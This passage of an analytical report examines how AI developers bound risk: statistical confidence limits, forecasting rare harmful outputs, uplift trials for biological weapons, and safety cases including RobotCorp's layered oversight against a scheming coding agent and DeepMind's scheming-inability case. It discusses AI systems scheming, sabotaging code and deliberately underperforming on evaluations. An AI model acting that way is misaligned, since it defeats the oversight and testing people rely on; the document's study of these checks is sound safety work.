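For a limit of 1 in 20,000 and 95% confidence, x is 0.00005 and y, the remaining doubt, is 0.05. The result is 0.05005, or about 5%. The limit has almost no effect on it because the doubt is a thousand times larger. On this reading, a company with 20,000 customers should expect about 1,000 losses a year, rather than the one or so that the limit seems to imply.

By the same formula, the company could guarantee outright that the risk is at most 1 in 20,000 if it were 99.9975% confident that the risk is at most 1 in 40,000. About 424,000 clean trials would provide that confidence if statistical confidence counted in full as degree of belief. But the company would also need to be equally certain that its test tasks were realistic and its checks worked, and it is hard to see how anyone could be.

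Bishop and colleagues call their result too conservative to be useful when it relies on prior belief alone. The guaranteed figure improves quickly with later experience, because a system that fails every time would soon be discovered. By their formula, 100 further customer-years without a failure would reduce the figure from 5% to about 1 in 4,200, and 1,000 would reduce it to about 1 in 14,500. These must be years of real use, or of tests just like it, and the company can't count the trials that produced the 95% confidence. The method never gives a figure below the original limit of 1 in 20,000, however many years pass without a failure.

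A company should therefore publish the evidence behind its confidence as well as the percentage. A reader who knows that an agent completed 59,900 trials without a failure can rule out that it fails every time under test conditions. But real use may differ from the tests, and the reader should still take the worst case seriously there.

In the early 1990s, the software that would shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant in an emergency was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the evidence could justify a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests on realistic demands supported it with high confidence. But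 nobody had stated how confident the regulators needed to be. The edition of IEC 61508 that Bishop and colleagues examined also gave no confidence level for its numerical limits.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A small test can provide more evidence if testers record how close each trial came to failure. A count of refusals doesn't distinguish a model that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering a dangerous request from one that had a 1 in 1 billion chance.

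Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance for each request and used the riskiest requests in a small sample to predict the riskiest in a much larger one. Their method works like this:

1. Draw a few hundred requests from the same source as those the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour, for example by sampling many answers or by reading the model's own probabilities for a specific answer.
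3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a straight line that relates a transformed version of each one to how rare such a request is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The transformation is −ln(−ln p). When p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a constant factor. If the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 1 million chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the chance will be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore predict the higher risk before any test produced a harmful answer.

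Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Some misses were very large, and the average error corresponds to a factor of about 50. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a substitute for the probability of harmful answers in general.

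The method's output is a forecast, not a bound, because it has no confidence level. The paper lists uncertainty estimates as future work. Its tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular model receives billions. The method also assumes that requests in use come from the same source as the test requests, which is false when attackers adapt to the model.

Later methods estimate narrower quantities more precisely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a given request produces a harmful answer. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces such answers often, then gives each answer less weight to reflect how rarely the original model would produce it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also aims to estimate precise probabilities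 for individual rare events, by searching the model's internal activity. Outsiders who can only send requests and read answers can't use these techniques.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce long answers, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and a tenth of those produce extreme ones, then extreme answers have a probability of 1 in 1,000, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than 1 in 10. The researchers estimated the probability of excessively long or repetitive output with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. OpenAI has a method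 that simulates deployment with realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when events are rare enough. A bound on harm in use needs both realistic requests and good precision about very rare events, and each of the available methods offers only one of these.

### Multiplying expert estimates

All these methods measure a model's behaviour. To estimate harm, an analyst also has to account for what people do with the model's output. To build a quantitative risk model, analysts break a route to harm into steps, ask experts for the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. The non-profit SaferAI and others have built such models for AI. The inputs are test results where they exist and expert judgement elsewhere, and the result is a probability of harm, usually given as a range.

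Multiplying uncertain probabilities quickly widens the range of the result. In Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons, two steps had ranges of 1–10% and the third had a range of 5–20%. The three low figures multiply to 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and the three high figures to 1 in 500. These results differ by a factor of 400, although no single input varies by more than a factor of ten. An average would hide this spread, and a company that wanted a bound would have to defend the high end.

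A safety case that multiplies experts' probability estimates would also have to show that the experts can judge such probabilities. Bishop and colleagues report that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on the distribution that describes their beliefs about a failure probability, and are very poor at estimating extremes. Asking more experts helps less if they have all read the same few studies. The product of their estimates also leaves out any route to harm that is missing from the model.

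Doubts about the steps in a safety case accumulate too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares two ways of combining them, adding the doubts and multiplying the confidence levels. For one part of a safety case, multiplication gave an overall confidence of 0.2 and addition gave zero. An overall confidence of 95% requires at least 95% confidence in every step, and if one step is at exactly 95%, all the others must be certain. With ten equally doubtful steps, each needs about 99.5%. The paper agrees with earlier researchers that reliable absolute probabilities may often be unattainable in practice.

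Risk models are still useful for comparisons. If better customer screening halves the probability of one step without changing the other figures, it halves the risk from that route, whatever those figures are. An analyst can defend that conclusion without knowing whether the total risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 200,000.

### Formal bounds on harm

Bengio and colleagues try to derive a bound from how a system learns instead of from tests or expert estimates. They propose an AI system that only predicts. Given a question, it estimates the probability that a statement is true. They address the risk that training accidentally produces a predictor with hidden goals, which would shade its answers to steer events. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

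Such a predictor could cause harm only if it underestimated danger consistently across many related questions, because otherwise the guardrail would stop it. In a simplified version of the argument, a harmful plan requires 100 separate underestimates, each with an even chance of arising by accident. If these errors are independent, the chance of all 100 is about 1 in 10^30. Training could make this pattern of errors likely if it rewarded predictors for the effects of their answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any such reward, so that training does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

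The proof assumes that training meets these requirements and that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones. It then sets an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that carries more than a stated level of risk when used behind the guardrail. This result has the form of a bounded-risk claim about the training process. It doesn't yet give a figure that a company could put in a contract, because someone would first have to measure how rare dangerous predictors are in a real design.

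The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse accurate predictions. It measures harm against the best prediction that the available data allow, so the predictor can miss a danger that the data don't reveal, and the bound can leave it out. One essential stage, which labels each source as an observed fact or somebody's claim, exists only as a list of requirements. The training rule also excludes the usual forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the effects of its outputs. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the chatbots and coding agents that people use today. Its value is that it identifies which properties of training a developer would have to establish, and a critic can challenge each one separately.

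### The RobotCorp safety case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a fictional example that combines many of these problems. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories, and wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The main claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million.

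The safety case divides the 1 in 10,000 like a budget:

| Source of harm | Limit for the three-month period |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| of which scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| of which mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |

"Scheming" here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions. The figures apply to all of RobotCorp's use of the agent in a quarter, not to each task, robot or year. If the company renewed the claim every quarter, 1 in 10,000 per quarter would add up to about 1 in 2,500 per year.

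The claim refers to harm "over the next 3 months", but the definition counts harm over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. A robot that leaves the factory in March could injure someone years later because of a flaw written in February. The three months are therefore best read as the period in which the agent writes code. Nobody could know that a quarter's code had caused no harm until the robots containing it had been scrapped.

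RobotCorp can't verify the scheming limit by direct testing, because the rule of three would require about 119,800 quarters without an incident, which is nearly 30,000 years for one company. It relies instead on layers of protection. Code oversight should catch harmful changes before they enter the product, and physical limits on the robots should prevent injury if harmful code gets through. A third layer, the argument that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, has so many weaknesses that the researchers expect to remove it.

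The paper doesn't yet specify how effective each layer must be, but testing layers separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once a quarter, oversight misses 1 attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 200 of the missed attempts. The probability of harm is then 1 in 40,000 per quarter. About 600 clean trials would support each layer's failure rate with 95% confidence, so 1,200 trials would replace the 119,800 needed to support the combined figure directly. The combined claim would have at least 90% confidence, because each layer's estimate adds at most 5% to the chance of error.

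This saving depends on the assumptions. Ten attempts a quarter instead of one would raise the probability to about 1 in 4,000. The trials would be planted flaws, and RobotCorp assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as its best reviewer and can spread an attack over many changes. RobotCorp would have to find someone who can plant flaws that subtle. The layers must also fail independently, and so must the automated tools within the oversight layer. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some problems are hard for every program. A well-hidden flaw might likewise get past every tool.

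The budget also has a gap. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. In the safety case, the claimed limit for the robots' code alone is 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming. The claim for the company's own systems is only "an acceptable residual risk", with no figure. If the risk from the code reached its limit, any risk from the company's systems would push the total over the allowance. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet divided the allowance between the two.

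Their list of unresolved problems also includes their main figure, 1 in 10,000, which they have neither derived nor assessed for confidence. Bloomfield, who worked on the 2011 result about confidence, is also a co-author here. By that result, even 95% confidence in the main claim would guarantee only that the risk is no higher than about 5%. Because RobotCorp has not yet gathered the evidence for its new safeguards, the researchers changed the decision that the safety case is meant to support. RobotCorp's head of product development must now decide whether to pay for the controls and tests that might one day justify deploying the agent, rather than whether to deploy it.

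## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The claim that RobotCorp's agent cannot scheme is an inability claim. Developers of real models have relied heavily on such claims, which are attractive because they seem to remove the need to estimate a probability. For example, if a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, nobody has to estimate how many people will ask it to.

### The inability argument

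Suppose the maker of a coding agent wants to show that the agent will not break into other companies' networks. The argument has four steps:

1. Name the harm: the agent breaks into a well-defended network and does serious damage.
2. Name an ability that the harm requires: the agent would have to find and exploit a software flaw that nobody has reported.
3. Test for the ability: the company gives the agent 50 programs with such flaws, and it exploits none of them.
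4. Infer that the harm is out of reach, whatever the agent or its users want.

If the argument works, the company doesn't need to know whether the agent is honest or whether its filters would stop a criminal.

Step 2 fails if the agent can get in another way, for example with a stolen password. Step 3 is weaker than it looks because, by the rule of three, 50 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of almost 6%, which could be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. The company can therefore claim only that the agent rarely succeeds, not that it cannot, so it needs to state a bound.

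In its system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in test is meant to show that the model has the ability, and typically requires an expensive trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. These work best when they are easier than the real task, since a model that fails the easier test is unlikely to manage the real task, though a model that passes may still be harmless.

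### Where the argument breaks

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. In the system card for ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and carries out long tasks, OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more ability. The product apparently changed while the testing organisation SecureBio was examining it. The agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of after a long series of searches. It then scored below an older model on some biology questions, but those scores were poor evidence of its full ability.

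A model's score also depends on how many attempts are counted. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. That is reasonable for biology, where checking an answer may take months in a laboratory, but it would be a mistake for hacking, where an attacker can run each program and see whether it works.

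Developers also have to use proxy tasks, since they can't ask volunteers to build a real biological weapon. Anthropic asked people to write plans for one, and admits that it isn't sure how help with a plan translates into help in the real world. Experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, adds that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but says it is unclear which combination would settle the question.

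A test can also become less useful as models improve. On one virology test, human experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treated a score at that level as a warning sign. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released with only its standard safeguards, scored higher. Anthropic concluded that the test no longer distinguished between models. The test could no longer show that a model was safe, though the high score didn't show that Sonnet 3.7 was dangerous.

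A test result describes only the model tested, with the tools the testers gave it. Google DeepMind allows for progress by setting "alert thresholds" low enough that models developed before the next regular test should not reach the dangerous level. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that between tests, developers try to add many of the abilities that the safety argument relies on the model lacking. For example, planning and understanding other minds make a model more useful but also better at deception.

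### The "cannot rule out" rule

Some developers deal with these doubts by acting as if a model has a dangerous ability until they can show that it doesn't. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this, and Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards on that basis in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The concern was that Opus 4 might have crossed the policy's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The plans averaged 25% without the model and 63% with it, an "uplift" of 2.53 times. Anthropic's analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the level of significant additional risk at 5 times.

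Opus 4 was therefore within the limit, and every participant made critical errors. But Anthropic decided the result was too close to rule the ability out. This was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for the Opus 4 group would have put the uplift above 2.8.

Anthropic still had to use its judgement, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. On two virology tasks, a score below 50% was supposed to rule out the ability, and a score above 80% was supposed to indicate it. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, which called for further evaluation. Anthropic cleared it anyway, partly because outside experts found it similar to its predecessor and partly because its uplift was only 1.70. The uplift trial used an earlier, probably less capable version of Sonnet 4.

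The stronger safeguards for Opus 4 included real-time filters on requests and answers, and extra protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as provisional. The company had them in place while it continued to evaluate the model, and might remove them if it found that Opus 4 did not reach the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and that several small improvements can add up to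 a large one. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before it. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking the same way.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a higher threshold, "Critical" cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of tests, the night before it published the notice. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and trigger a review of risky actions.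 The notice gives no test scores, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision was.

Anthropic's recent judgements about biology have gone the other way. It now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance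 warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Evaluations that need scarce experts are hard to repeat every time a model improves. MCNAIR, which independently assessed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test it knew of for the higher threshold dated from May.

Anthropic treated Opus 4 as dangerous in 2025 because of doubt about the model, but in 2026 it did not treat Mythos 5 as having crossed the higher threshold, despite doubt about that model too. The practical difference may be small because, as the LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) points out, Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds although it thought Mythos 5 had crossed only one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public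 gets Fable, which is the same model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The LessWrong post proposes warning levels between the thresholds, which would track how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. With such levels, outsiders would at least know how much doubt leads to which safeguard.

### A trial with 153 novices

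Most of this evidence comes from written tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people in a laboratory instead. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included Claude Opus 4, and ran without safety filters. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

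The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not statistically significant.

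Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

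Hong and colleagues warn against using these results as an estimate of the worst case. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But a determined attacker might use the models more skilfully, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a bound

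The main result does not rule out that AI gave real help. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and with only nine successes in total, few results would have been surprising. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

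The confidence interval is more informative. It ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The two trials measured different things, but this range includes the factor of 2.53 from Anthropic's trial of written plans, so the laboratory result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious about Opus 4.

A developer that only had to report "no significant difference" would benefit from running a bad trial. It could recruit ten people per group and give them a task that nobody can finish. An equivalence test removes this incentive by reversing the starting assumption. (Statisticians call the one-sided version used here a non-inferiority test.) It works like this:

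1. Before the trial, the developer states the most added help it would tolerate, such as a doubling of the success rate.
2. The test assumes that the model gives at least that much help.
3. The developer can reject this assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit.

A small trial has a wide interval, so it usually fails to show that a model's effect is below a set limit. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not have excluded a doubling, because its interval extends to 2.62. It would have excluded a tripling, but a developer that picks the limit after seeing the interval can always pick one high enough for the model to pass.

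A trial would need many more people to rule out that AI doubles novices' success rate. If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided and AI makes no difference, the trial would need about 620 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. If AI actually multiplies the success rate by 1.4, the trial would need about 2,000 per group. Researchers could use fewer people by measuring an easier task, but they would then have to argue that help with the easier task predicts help with the whole process.

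Like an equivalence test, Anthropic's trial of written plans compared the uplift with a stated limit. But Anthropic used its best estimate of the uplift rather than the top of a confidence interval. If it had used the top of the interval, even Sonnet 4 might have failed. The Sonnet 4 group scored 42%, so the uplift would have reached the limit of 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 15% instead of 25%. Anthropic reported the internet group's score as 25% ± 13%, and if that is a margin of error, 15% is within it.

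Even a good equivalence test bounds only the added help, not the harm that follows from it.

### Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. They claimed that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how people are watching it. Gemini did poorly on tests of both.

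If the harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. So the argument would still hold if one set of tests turned out to be wrong. It also avoids having to show that the model has no bad intentions, which is harder.

Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing this safety case and published their findings in April 2026. They praised its clear structure, its thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them, and found it unusually open about its own weaknesses. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use. For example, Gemini might have underperformed deliberately, and DeepMind mainly tested the model without all the tools it would have in real use.

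The reviewers' most serious objection is to the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither harmful change needed stealth to get past ordinary checks. A model also might not need to work out its situation if an employee's instructions already describe it.

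Knight Capital is a weak example because the reviewers count only losses above $1 billion as severe. Both cases were accidents, and the safety case is mainly about scheming, but its main claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" isn't limited to scheming. The CrowdStrike case is therefore a fair objection to the claim as written. It also suggests that a scheming model with access to the right system might need only one harmful change that looks like a mistake to cause severe harm.

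DeepMind also didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case, or say whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It listed several doubts, including that AI systems can act too fast for human oversight and that it had few human scores for comparison. But it didn't estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

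The review may be too harsh. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, but they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. As research, the safety case succeeded in one respect, because DeepMind stated its argument clearly enough for outsiders to find the step that fails.

### Testing at the end

Barrett and colleagues also complain that the safety case covers only the finished model and not how the company built it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan make a broader version of this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say safety cases for frontier models typically justify release on the grounds that the developer tested the model at the end and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Tests, such as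 firing birds into it, are only one part of the argument for its safety.

They also criticise the structure of some of these arguments. In one published template for an inability argument about hacking, test results directly support the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template leaves out the reasoning in between, such as why a system that fails the tests would also fail against real targets.

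Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the work they criticise gives some attention to development, since Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss safety cases that cover a system's whole life and Hilton and colleagues mention steps during development. AI developers also have a harder task than engine makers. They don't choose a model's abilities one by one, and training can produce abilities that nobody planned, so they need tests to find out what the model can do.

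Even so, a developer can do more than test. Feakins and colleagues suggest changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons. If a developer removed material about weapons from the training data and the model then failed the tests, the removal would provide a reason for the failure other than poor testing. The developer would still have to check that the model couldn't work out the missing knowledge or look it up online.

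The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection. He argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

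## Harms that nobody has foreseen

A harm is unforeseen if the risk assessment left out either the harm itself or the route by which it happens. Developers can't collect evidence about a risk until somebody thinks of it. Most safety claims and tests start from a list of harms, and the largest risk may be missing from that list.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* later added research categories for emerging capabilities. These steps are sensible, but an outsider still can't tell from them how much risk the list leaves out.

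### What each kind of claim leaves out

If each of the coding agent's forty listed harms has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in a year, the chance that any of them happens is at most about 1 in 500. But if the agent also has a 1 in 100 chance that year of causing a harm that isn't on the list, the customer's real risk could be about six times as high, even though all forty claims are true.

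A bounded-risk claim about a listed harm covers every way that harm could happen, including ways nobody has foreseen. For example, a limit on the probability that an agent permanently destroys a customer's data applies however the data is destroyed. A million realistic test runs might reveal a way that nobody had considered. But if the company calculates the probability by multiplying the probabilities of known steps, its evidence doesn't cover unforeseen ways of destroying the data.

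The claim "The agent will do no harm" nominally covers every harm, including those nobody has foreseen. If an unforeseen harm occurs, the claim is false, and the company can't reply that the harm was out of scope. That would help a customer who had the claim in a contract. But the claim has no better evidence behind it than the forty bounded claims, because the company's testers looked for the same forty harms in both cases. With the bounded claims, the customer can at least see which harms the testers looked for. Supporters of the precautionary principle would treat the possibility of other harms as a reason not to release the agent.

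An absolute claim about a hazard can be more useful than one about harm. If a test environment has no internet connection, a model inside it can't attack outside companies over the internet, even by methods nobody has imagined. The company running the test needs to keep checking that the environment is disconnected, but it doesn't need to list the possible attacks.

### Searching for missing hazards

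ISO 21448, the standard for driver assistance and automated driving systems that can cause harm even when they work as designed, makes the search for unforeseen dangers an explicit task. Engineers sort driving scenarios in two ways:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car brakes for a stopped vehicle in daylight | Engineers have found that the camera misses pedestrians at dusk |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tried the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has tried the scenario, and the car would cause harm |

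Manufacturers reduce the known dangerous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the system operates. To find unknown ones that they can then fix, they drive long distances on varied routes and simulate unusual combinations of weather, road and traffic. They must also argue that the scenarios still undiscovered pose an acceptably low risk, for example by meeting a target for distance driven without a dangerous event. Following the standard therefore produces a growing catalogue of scenarios and a rule for when to stop searching, but it doesn't prove that the catalogue is complete.

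Sometimes a scenario is "unknown" only because nobody asked about it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". Dobbe treats a crossing truck as a predictable scenario, which it surely is.

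A structured hazard search makes such omissions less likely. Dobbe recommends the approach of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a state that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions. Analysts identify the states a system should never enter, then ask how its controls could let it enter them. Leveson distinguishes four kinds of control error. If a coding agent is moving a customer's database, it could:

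- take an unsafe action, such as deleting the wrong table;
- omit a necessary action, such as making a backup;
- act at the wrong time, such as deleting the old copy before the new one is complete;
- stop an action too soon or continue it for too long.

Checking every command for these errors will probably reveal hazards that an unstructured discussion would miss, but somebody must first identify the commands and losses that matter. Dobbe therefore wants the analysis to include a system's users and the institutions around it, because a model's designers control only some of the conditions that lead to accidents.

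Dobbe also follows Leveson in doubting that probabilities are always the best way to understand safety, because one low figure can cover many dangerous scenarios without describing any of them. That criticism is fair when a company publishes a bound without the analysis behind it. But a customer can't learn from a list of forbidden states how likely the system is to enter one, so the customer needs both the list and the bound.

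### Estimating how much is missing

Testers can sometimes estimate how often unfamiliar failures will occur without knowing what they are. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War. Testers run a number of sessions, sort the failures into kinds, and count the kinds that appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is

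number of kinds seen once ÷ number of sessions.

If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 test sessions, the estimated chance that a new session will have a kind of failure the tests never found is 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. In a million sessions of real use, the company should expect about 1,200 such sessions.

To see why this works, suppose a kind of failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions. The chance that it appears in exactly one of n sessions is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), since that session could be any of the n. The chance that it first appears in the last session is p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is smaller by a factor of n. This factor is the same for every p, so adding up all the kinds gives the formula, even if we don't know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

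The result is an estimate, not a bound. With slightly different luck, the testers might have seen 8 or 16 kinds of harm exactly once, and the estimate would have been 0.08% or 0.16%. If they had seen no kind exactly once, the estimate would have been zero, which nobody should believe.

Like the rule of three, the method works only if future sessions resemble the tested ones. If customers start letting the agent run their payroll, the tested sessions are a poor guide to what will go wrong. An attacker breaks the assumption deliberately. A failure that occurs in one ordinary session in a billion can occur in every session run by an attacker who knows how to cause it.

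Finally, the estimate doesn't measure severity. The 12 kinds might all be formatting mistakes, and the next kind might delete a hospital's records. The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures. If they put "deletes a log file" and "deletes a live database" in the same category, the first lost database won't count as a new kind of failure.

### Recording doubts and limiting the claim

In a safety case, a "defeater" is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument behind it. If a company claims that a human reviewer will stop dangerous commands, one defeater is that the reviewer sees 500 commands a day and approves nearly all of them. The company can keep a register of defeaters and either answer each one with evidence or openly accept the remaining doubt.

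One doubt about the RobotCorp safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is that the agent might become more capable during the three months the claim covers. The paper also recommends that the decision-maker record what they don't understand and whether it matters. It treats unease as a clue that the safety argument may have a flaw nobody has written down. Recording doubts takes little effort, but a short list of them can mean either that the argument is sound or that nobody tried hard to attack it.

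A company can also state the conditions under which its claim stops applying. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its argument about misalignment. One was a new model trained with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as its predecessor. Another was the use of a new model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see what it was doing.

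Conditions like these help with unforeseen harms because a change in the system or its use triggers them, whether or not anyone has predicted its effects. The safety margin in the EU Code also leaves room for some errors that a developer can't list in advance. But the list of conditions can be incomplete too, and a condition works only if somebody notices that it has been met.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the list

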